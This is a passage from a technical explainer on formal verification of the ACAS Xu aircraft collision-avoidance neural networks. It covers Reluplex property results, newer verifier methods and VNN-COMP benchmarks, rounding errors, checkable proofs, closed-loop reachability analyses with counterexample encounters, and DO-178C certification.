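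- **Property 3.** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. "Clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory.
- **Property 8.** The aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The intruder is up to 10 nautical miles away, behind the ownship and to its right, on nearly the same heading, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. The network must advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn.

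| Property | What the network must do | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give "clear of conflict" a good enough score when a slow intruder is far away | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Never score it worst in the same situation | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | Alert when an intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4 | Alert when a slower intruder is close ahead and flying the same way | 42 | All proved | 3 |
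| 5 | Advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Advise "clear of conflict" or continue a weak left turn | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Switch from a weak right to a strong left turn for a nearby intruder | 1 | Proved | 28 |
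| 10 | Advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Of the 171 queries, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 unanswered. The finished ones took about ten days of computing in total.

The counterexample to property 8, which took 40,102 seconds to find, showed a real defect, because at that input the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. The developers had already seen the discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The counterexample does not show a collision, since the intruder is behind the other aircraft and they have 100 seconds left before they lose vertical separation.

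Property 2 is harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks but decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour whatever they advised before. This explains why a network might continue a turn when the intruder is far away, but not obviously why "clear of conflict" should score worse than every other advisory, including a turn in the opposite direction. At least some of the properties were therefore guesses about good behaviour, and a refuted property may mean that the guess was wrong.

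The proofs are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. In property 3, the aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn started at that point would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. The property is a reasonable test of the network's consistency, but an alert that late would hardly help. It also covers only about one 40-millionth of the volume of the network's input space, though volume does not measure how often a situation occurs. Property 7 covers the entire input space of one network, but Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

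### Small changes to the input

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the advisory. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether the best advisory stayed the same when each input variable changed by at most δ. For three of the inputs, they proved that it did for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. For the other two, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change of up to 0.025 did. These proofs took between one second and about four hours.

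A collision avoidance network can't be robust everywhere, because its advice has to change somewhere between "turn" and "clear of conflict". The two inputs with failures may lie near such a boundary. To judge whether 0.025 is enough, one would have to convert it into feet and degrees and compare it with the errors of real sensors, which the paper does not do.

A stronger version, global robustness, requires similar inputs to produce similar scores across the whole input space. The solver tests this by comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

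### Faster methods

The Reluplex team later developed a successor called Marabou. Other groups took different approaches, which the small example network can illustrate. Suppose x can now be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum of y is 1.

Interval methods pass the lowest and highest possible values of each unit to the next layer. Each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the calculated upper limit for y is 2 and the proof fails. The intervals do not record that the two units can never be positive at the same time. Splitting the input range at 0 solves this. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is at most 0, the first unit does, so y is at most 1 in both cases.

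Star-set methods use linear constraints to describe exactly which combinations of values a layer can produce. Here the outputs of the two hidden units form two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and y is at most 1 on both. Each unit whose state is undecided can double the number of pieces, so some tools instead use approximate stars or zonotopes, simpler shapes that still keep some of the connections between values.

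Bound-propagation methods enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For a total b between −1 and 1, the upper line is

ReLU(b) ≤ (b + 1)/2

Adding the limits for the two hidden units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, and the proof succeeds without a split. On larger networks the lines are usually too loose to avoid splitting, so the solver adjusts their slopes and splits the problem into branches where necessary. Graphics processors can do these calculations for many branches at once.

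### The networks as a benchmark

Since 2020, developers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the results for ACAS Xu, which consists of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Some of them were:

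| Tool | Main method | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with splitting | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | Several methods combined | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| NNV | Star sets | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Bound propagation without splitting | 54 | 38 | 0 |
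| Agate | Intervals with splitting | 85 | 0 | 46 |

Three tools answered every query, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The first 45 queries in the results appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding startup time. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it finished. PyRAT ran on a graphics processor, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a speedup of several thousand times.

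SuperSimple, which its developer deliberately kept basic, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. This suggests that splitting is essential even for networks this small.

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which adds 15 queries to the original 171. Katz and colleagues had left out properties 3 and 4 for three networks that cover aircraft with at least a minute of vertical separation and no alert in force, where not alerting may be correct. Together with the many counterexamples to property 2, this suggests that most of the 47 refuted queries probably do not mean that a network is dangerous.

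Verifying these networks is now routine enough to be taught in a software tutorial. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, available since MATLAB R2026a, shows users how to check all of the competition's ACAS Xu properties. The networks are no longer much use for ranking the best tools, but the leaders' results still differ on isomorphic ACAS Xu, a newer set of 50 queries built on the networks. α,β-CROWN answered all 50, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38.

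### What this means for larger networks

The ACAS Xu networks are unusually suitable for verification because they have only five inputs. Halving the range of each input produces 2⁵ = 32 smaller boxes, and within a smaller box the bounds establish that more units are always active or always inactive. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For large networks, solvers usually have to split on the units instead, considering separately the cases where a unit is active and inactive.

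Ladner and colleagues report results for several larger networks:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

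Verification tools can now handle networks with far more than 300 units. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But the number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which is too small a change to affect the state of most units. For the much smaller traffic-sign networks, the tools found 36 counterexamples and proved no properties.

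The organizers of several sets removed easy queries, so the figures also don't measure how often the tools succeed on ordinary ones. Another set uses image classifiers that their developers trained to be easy to verify. The best tool answered 38 of 60 queries about them, but nearly a third of those 60 were queries that α,β-CROWN had already failed to answer within 1,000 seconds. Of all 60,000 queries that the developers tried, about 5% timed out.

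The proofs about images are also narrower than those about ACAS Xu. Each input to an ACAS Xu network has a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a whole class of encounters with a few numbers. But nobody can describe "all images that contain a stop sign" by giving a range of values for each pixel. Most image queries therefore test whether small changes to one particular image could change its classification, and the resulting proof gives no guarantee about other photographs.

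The competition's verification for language has been even more limited. One set of problems concerns chatbots, and includes checking whether a small classifier always recognizes when users ask if they are talking to a machine. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers that a separate, larger language model has calculated from the sentence. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model. The results for ACAS Xu are good evidence that engineers could verify a small controller with few inputs, but little evidence that anyone could prove comparable properties of a large general-purpose model.

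### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format has too few digits to store the extra 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result of a calculation therefore depends on the number format and the order of operations. A network with the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two processors.

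Rounding also affects the solver. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used 64-bit floating-point numbers. Every 5,000 pivots, their program measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded one millionth, rebuilt the equations from the original ones. Most runs needed no more than two rebuilds. The researchers acknowledged that this precaution increased confidence but did not guarantee a correct answer.

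*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that the problem is more than theoretical by describing how to construct images that exploit rounding errors to defeat a verifier's guarantee. It concludes that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no protection against malicious inputs. An aircraft is less likely to meet an input designed to exploit rounding, but when the two best advisories have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one the crew receives.

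One way to allow for rounding error is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary, for instance that a score stays below 1,499 instead of 1,500. The score in the real system then stays below 1,500 as long as rounding changes it by less than 1. Engineers still have to show that the rounding error is that small for the processor and program on the aircraft.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and the competition regularly exposes mistakes in them. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such failures, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, had 1. Not all of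 these were false proofs. Agate's developer blamed its poor result partly on a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

Rounding complicates even this check. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to miss the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the box. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not count the counterexample against a tool that claims to have proved the property.

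Comparing the tools' answers exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the organizers include problems with known answers. One set encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its developers made hard to find with the usual searches. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer.

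Without such checks, a false proof can go unnoticed. On a set of 200 queries about image networks called vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof of every property, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's results may be correct, but it gave three wrong answers on ACAS Xu. The developers of the transformer set removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not reveal false proofs.

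The scoring does not require a proof. SobolBox tests many inputs, estimates the range of the outputs and declares a property proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong. On ACAS Xu, the tool declared 115 properties proved and earned full points for each. The verdicts were all correct on these small networks, but sampling provides the same kind of evidence as a simulation.

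Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it came second overall with no wrong answers in the main part of the competition. Despite this strong result, a certifying authority could not assume that any person had understood all of the code. The same is true to some extent of any large verifier.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, whichever program found it. To make proofs equally easy to check, researchers have built solvers that record each proof in a form that a much simpler program can verify. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that directly verifying a solver optimized for speed is usually impractical, but that with these recorded proofs, engineers need to trust only the simple checker.

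*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the form of such a proof. It is a tree that follows the solver's splits. At the end of each branch is a list of multipliers that combine the remaining linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. In the small network with x limited to 0.4, the first unit is active and the second is inactive, so the constraints for an output of at least 0.5 are

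y − x = 0, −x ≥ −0.4, y ≥ 0.5

Adding the last two gives y − x ≥ 0.1. Subtracting the first leaves 0 ≥ 0.1, which is false. The multipliers are −1, 1 and 1, and anyone can use them to confirm the contradiction without knowing how the solver found them.

The checker can use exact fractions because it does much less work than the solver. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time it needs to check one list of multipliers grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and numbers involved. Rounding errors in the solver no longer matter, because a wrong list fails the check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore treats the solver as untrusted.

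Marabou can produce these proofs, and its developers first built the checker into the same program. A bug in the checker could still cause it to accept a false proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a separate checker, written in a language that also allowed its developers to prove the checker correct. It was the first of its kind for neural networks.

The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can rise exponentially with the number of units. Reluplex made 548,496 splits for property 6 on one small network, so a proof that followed them all would have 548,497 branches, each with its own list of multipliers. The newer methods should produce shorter proofs because they need fewer splits.

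A checked proof also covers only the constraints in the query. It does not show that the query describes the right property, or that the result still holds when the program on the aircraft rounds its numbers. In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs among their next steps. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still described requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

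## Proofs and failures over whole encounters

ACAS Xu gives new advice every second, and a series of decisions can end in an NMAC even if each one satisfies its property.

Suppose the property is that the network must advise a turn whenever an intruder is close ahead and approaching. Two aircraft at the same altitude, 8,000 feet apart, fly straight towards each other at 200 feet per second each, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, and keeps alternating every second. All 20 decisions satisfy the property. But each right turn undoes the left turn before it, so the ownship's heading is never more than 3 degrees from where it started. In 20 seconds the ownship moves about 105 feet sideways, far short of the 500 it needs. A strong turn held in either direction would have kept the aircraft about 2,000 feet apart.

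Ruling this out takes closed-loop verification, a proof about the whole cycle of advisory, aircraft motion and next advisory.

### Following sets of states forward

A simulation follows one encounter at a time, while reachability analysis follows a whole set of them at once. The program divides the possible states into small cells and begins with all the cells in which an encounter can start. It then repeats three steps for each second:

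1. For each cell in the set, a network verifier finds every advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell.
2. For each of these advisories, the program calculates where the aircraft could be one second later.
3. Every cell that overlaps with the result goes into the next set.

If no set contains an NMAC, no encounter that starts in the first set can lead to one. If the set stops changing, the guarantee holds indefinitely.

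The calculated sets are larger than the real ones, and the excess grows with every step. Suppose the cells are 100 feet wide and the aircraft get exactly 250 feet closer each second. Aircraft that are 1,000 to 1,100 feet apart will be 750 to 850 feet apart a second later. That range touches two cells, and the program keeps both whole, so the set now runs from 700 to 900 feet. After another second it covers three cells, and after ten seconds it is 1,100 feet wide, although the real distances still span only 100 feet. The network's advice adds to the excess. If the network advises left in one half of a cell and right in the other, the program has to allow both turns from the whole cell, including paths the network would never produce.

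A calculated set that reaches an NMAC therefore doesn't prove that the network is unsafe. Smaller cells reduce the excess, but the program takes longer to check them all.

### Proofs for simpler systems

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied this method to two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, did the same in 2020 for networks that they had trained on an early ACAS sXu table. All three systems have smaller networks than the compressed ACAS Xu prototype, and the two that advise turns were tested at one pair of speeds each:

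| System | Networks | Main restriction | Cells | Time to find the advisories | Smallest separation proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 9 | Intruder in level flight | 653,600 | 5.5 processor-hours | 390 feet vertically |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | Speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second | 74.1 million | 227 processor-hours | 1,046 feet horizontally |
| Early sXu | 50 | Speeds of 186 and 142 feet per second | 34.6 million | About 4 hours per network | 1,000 feet horizontally |

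(The separations are for the moment when the aircraft meet in the other dimension.)

The sXu result depended on cell size. The calculated set reached a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with 6.9 million cells but not with 34.6 million smaller ones.

The proofs allow for different amounts of error in how the aircraft fly. For VerticalCAS, the ownship's acceleration can differ from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, though the guaranteed gap then shrinks to 101 feet. The HorizontalCAS proof at first required exact turns and an intruder that flew straight. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily, after which the proof allowed errors of 0.2 degrees per second in both aircraft's turn rates. They could not prove safety for two aircraft of equal speed, because an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC whatever the networks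 advise.

Pilot delay and sensor errors led to the same kind of repeated reversal as in the invented example. When the VerticalCAS pilot could respond up to three seconds late, the ownship might still be climbing under an old advisory after the network had switched to a descent, and the network would then reverse again. Forbidding a second reversal, as ACAS Xa does, restored the proof. With position errors of 5%, HorizontalCAS could alternate between strong left and right turns, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove it safe.

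A network can also fail a test of single decisions and still be safe over the whole encounter. Irfan and colleagues sampled regions in which the sXu table always gives the same advisory and checked whether the networks gave it throughout. The median network did so in 99.7% of the sampled volume, but the worst did so in only 67%. The proof of safety over whole encounters still succeeded for the speeds tested.

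### Small regions of the original networks

The 45 compressed ACAS Xu networks are harder to analyse because their inputs include both aircraft's speeds and give the intruder's position as a distance and an angle. The angle in particular makes the sets hard to calculate tightly, and the other studies of turns avoided it by training networks on x and y coordinates.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues compared two verification tools, nnenum and NNV, on the five compressed networks for aircraft at the same altitude. They chose ten encounters, including a head-on approach and several overtakes. Speeds were fixed, the intruder flew straight, and the networks gave advice every two seconds instead of every second. In each encounter, the ownship could start anywhere in a box of 10,000 by 400 feet. Both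 tools proved all ten encounters safe, but nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours.

Much of the computation comes from sets that split. If every set leads to two possible advisories, there are 512 sets after ten decisions. A program that does not record which advisory belongs to which set would have to combine them all, producing 781,250 sets.

The two tools also predicted different paths for the ownship in two of the ten encounters. In ordinary simulations from the same starting points, their paths for one overtake differed by up to about 1,100 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect the cause is small differences in how the tools calculate aircraft motion, which can lead to a different advisory and then to a different path. Both paths were safe, but a proof about one tool's version of the encounter may not apply exactly to the other's.

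### Searching backwards from a collision

The ten boxes cover a tiny part of the situations for which the networks were designed. Bak and Tran tried to cover all of them, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and every direction and heading. Each encounter begins with the aircraft farther apart than the networks' range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles).

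Their other assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the ownship turns at once and at exactly the advised rate, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the ownship also flies straight. Real equipment has to work in harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

Bak and Tran simplified the problem by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network, a step called quantization. Their coarsest grid has steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, so the network needs to run only once per cell. This works for a network of any size, as long as it has few inputs.

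They also reversed the direction of the search. Few states lead to an NMAC, so starting from the NMACs leaves much less to check:

1. Divide all the NMAC states into cells. On the coarsest grid there are 4 position squares, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 possible last advisories and 2 cases for altitude (already level, or converging). That makes 1,267,200 cells.
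2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The last advisory gives the turn rate, so this step is exact.
3. Run the network on every grid cell in the result, once for each advisory that could have come before. Keep only the cells in which the network really gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cells remain or until the aircraft are far enough apart for an encounter to begin.

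If no cells remain for any of the NMAC states, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a possible start, Bak and Tran replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the original networks avoid the NMAC, the grid is too coarse, so they make it finer and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks failed too.

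### Four encounters that end in an NMAC

Bak and Tran published the starting positions of four such encounters, which makes it possible to calculate what would have happened if the ownship had ignored the networks and flown straight:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Distance in the NMAC (feet) | Distance if the ownship had flown straight (feet) |
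|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast intruder crossing from the left | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | About 490 |
| B: fast intruder overtaking | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | About 4,260 |
| C: two fast aircraft, converging in altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 499 | About 56,000 on reaching the same altitude |
| D: slower intruder crossing from the right | 111 | 390 | Under 500 | About 75 |

In encounters B and C, the networks caused the NMAC. The intruder in B comes from behind and would have passed well clear, but the networks advise right turns for the last 54 seconds, which bring the ownship back into the intruder's path. In C, the aircraft start 75 seconds away from reaching the same altitude. On a straight course, they would have been more than nine nautical miles apart by then. Instead, a long right turn puts the ownship on nearly the same heading as the intruder, and the two are still close together when they reach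 the same altitude. This NMAC is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit.

The aircraft in A and D were already on course for an NMAC, and the networks failed to prevent it. In A, the networks advised a weak right turn for most of the encounter. A strong turn in either direction, held from the first alert, would have kept the ownship at least 2,500 feet from the intruder's path. Bak and Tran suggest that the range in A may be too short for such a slow ownship, since the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within it, but the choice of turn seems a more likely cause.

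The problem in D probably comes from how the networks receive the intruder's direction. An intruder directly behind the ownship is at both −180 and 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the input range. As the intruder passes through this direction, the advice jumps from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

Bak and Tran then looked for a safe range of speeds. For an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots) is faster than most unmanned aircraft fly, and the search found encounter C between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole NMAC zone in half a second, so the proof does not strictly rule out an NMAC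 between two checks.

Rounding made the search very fast. At the speeds used for HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on the same server, compared with 227 processor-hours for the forward method. Their proof applies only if the aircraft's software rounds its inputs in the same way, a condition the forward proof doesn't need. Bak and Tran confirmed the counterexamples without rounding, so those don't depend on it either.

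### Does the original table fail too?

Bak and Tran did not test the decision table the networks learned from, so it is unclear whether the table fails in the same encounters. Simulating the table from the four published starting points would show whether it fails in those cases.

The jump in encounter D looks like a fault of the compression, since a correctly computed table should have the same scores at −180 and 180 degrees. The other three encounters have no similar sign of where the fault lies. But the table had about as many NMACs as the final networks in the 2018 simulations, so it must also fail in some of that simulated traffic.

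For the early sXu system, Irfan and colleagues applied the same reachability analysis to the table and the networks. With exact turns, the analysis guaranteed 781 feet of separation for the table and 1,000 for the networks. With turn-rate errors of 0.1 degrees per second, the guarantees fell to 410 feet for the table and 819 for the networks, so the analysis could no longer prove the table safe. When both aircraft started at the same altitude and turned exactly, the table's guarantee was slightly larger, at 2,756 feet compared with 2,601 for the networks.

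These figures are lower limits on the real separation. They are a reason not to assume that replacing the networks with the full table would eliminate a failure, though they don't show that the table is less safe than the networks.

### Combining safe regions with network proofs

Another approach checks the network's decisions one at a time instead of following the aircraft through the encounter. It uses "safeable" advisories, from the proofs about the ACAS Xa table. An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. If a network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable state cannot end in an NMAC. Checking single decisions is enough only if the property checked is this strong.

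Julian and colleagues tried this in 2019 on an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units. Reluplex can only handle straight boundaries, so they replaced the curved edges of the safeable regions with line segments that slightly overestimated the unsafe area. The networks do not receive the closing speed, so the researchers also assumed that two aircraft that meet horizontally might stay together indefinitely. Reluplex completed 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples. In about two-thirds of them, the network advised "clear of conflict" when another advisory would have been safeable.

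The line segments were probably not the cause, since using finer ones in a separate test hardly changed the number of counterexamples. A more serious problem is that the property can be too strict for any network to satisfy. In some situations, "climb" is the only safeable advisory on one side of a point and "descend" is the only one on the other, so the network would have to switch at exactly that point, and switching even a foot too early would violate the property. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some leeway in where it switches.

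Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, made the link between the two kinds of proof rigorous. They start from a hybrid-system proof that any controller is safe for unlimited time if each of its decisions meets a condition. Their program turns this condition into queries about the network. If every query succeeds, the safety proof applies to the network, and nobody has to calculate how sets of aircraft move.

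The condition contains curves, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. The program first approximates them with straight lines and uses nnenum to search for violations. It then checks each apparent violation against the exact curves. Each input lies in a region where no ReLU unit changes state and the network is a linear formula, so the exact check has only a few unknowns. Without this check, the program would have failed to prove one of the networks safe.

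Teuber and colleagues tested eight vertical networks, also with six layers of 45 units, against intruders in level flight. The results depended on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours per network |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not climb" or "do not descend" | Both proved safe | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute | Both unsafe, with 34,658 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples | 5.2 to 5.5 |
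| Stronger versions of climb or descend | All four unsafe, with 5,259 to 11,323 regions | 3.7 to 4.9 |

In one failure, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. The two "safe" networks are safe only in a limited sense. The analysis left out the advice "clear of conflict", which accounted for most of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues had found, and both networks had counterexamples when Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend.

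In *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues reduce the work differently. They first identify the critical states, where the choice of advisory decides whether the encounter ends safely, and then check the network exhaustively on those states. They tested the method on a simplified two-dimensional game.

Encounters A to D show that the 45 compressed networks are not safe over their full operating range, so none of these methods can prove that they are. Such a proof would require retraining or restricting the networks first. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification competition still tested these networks only on single decisions.

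### Are the failures too rare to matter?

One can object that a search through every possible encounter will find absurd ones. Bak and Tran's own simulations give this objection some support. They drew 150 million encounters at the same altitude evenly from the whole operating range, and about 11 in a million ended in an NMAC. If both aircraft simply flew straight, an intruder 62,000 feet away would pass within 500 feet with a probability of roughly

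1,000 / (2π × 62,000) ≈ 0.26%

or 2,600 in a million. Under ideal conditions, then, the networks prevent about 99% of NMACs. When they did fail, the ownship was flying at 79 knots on average and the intruder at 591. Such a slow drone will seldom share its altitude with such a fast aircraft, and an encounter model based on real traffic would give these cases very little weight.

Not all the failures are at extreme speeds. In encounter D, the ownship flies at 66 knots and the intruder at 231, plausible speeds for a small drone and a turboprop. None of the 150 million random simulations produced an NMAC with an intruder slower than 550 knots, so anyone relying on them might have concluded that slower intruders were safe. For aircraft converging in altitude, as in encounter C, the simulations produced only about one NMAC in 20 million encounters.

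The failure rate also depends heavily on what the intruder does. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, found about 8 NMACs per million random encounters when the intruder flew straight, but 411 to 599 when it held a constant turn. Some of the NMACs with a turning intruder may have been unavoidable, because a fast intruder can turn into a slow ownship whatever advice the ownship follows. But aircraft turn often, so the straight-flight figure is too optimistic an estimate for real traffic.

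These failures disprove any claim that the networks are safe throughout their operating range. The model included no sensor errors or slow pilots, so neither can explain the failures. As with the counterexamples for the ACAS Xa table, however, the failures do not show that the networks are more dangerous than the table on average.

A complete ACAS Xu might still have avoided some of the four NMACs by advising a climb or descent as well as a turn.

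## What a regulator would accept from a learned version

Bak and Tran found encounters that rule out certifying the 45 compressed networks as they are, but a manufacturer could train better ones. To install them in an aircraft, the manufacturer would have to satisfy rules the industry wrote for programs that people design line by line.

### From requirement to code

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It sets objectives for how developers write and check a program, with more objectives where a fault could do more harm, but it sets no limit on how often the program may fail. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for software with no effect on safety.

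Developers break the system's requirements into more detailed ones and write code for each. They must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code and tests. Suppose ACAS Xu must issue no RA below 1,000 feet. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the height with 1,000 and test it at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 feet.

Because the tests come from the requirements, they can miss code that no requirement calls for. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program blocks an RA when the aircraft is too low or a stall warning is active, level A requires three tests: one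 with neither condition, one with only the first and one with only the second. If the tests never reach a piece of code, either the code is unnecessary or a requirement or test is missing.

### Why a table fits and weights do not

ACAS X divides into code and data. The algorithms in the equipment standard serve as requirements for the code, and EUROCAE lets manufacturers choose the programming language. DO-178C lets developers verify data such as the tables separately from the code that reads it, so a manufacturer can compare its copy of the tables with the official copy, number by number. The manufacturer must also test the code that interpolates between entries. MathWorks warns in *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions.

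Each entry in the table is the expected cost of one advisory in one situation. If specialists dislike the advice for that situation, they can find the entry and change it, which affects only nearby situations.

A network also consists of code and data, but testing the code reveals almost nothing about whether the advice is right. The program repeatedly multiplies, adds and replaces negative totals with zero. A typical input produces both negative and positive totals, so a single test can run every statement and produce both outcomes of the only decision. The program would pass just as easily with random weights. The advice depends on the 13,305 weights and biases in each network, and an engineer cannot trace any of them to a requirement because each one affects the advice in many situations.

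However, weights are no harder to copy than table entries. If RTCA and EUROCAE published official networks, manufacturers could compare their weights with the official file in the same way. The committees would then have to justify the networks mainly through simulation, as they now do for the tables. Researchers have concentrated on a harder case, in which a manufacturer replaces the official table with its own network.

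### Networks with stored exceptions

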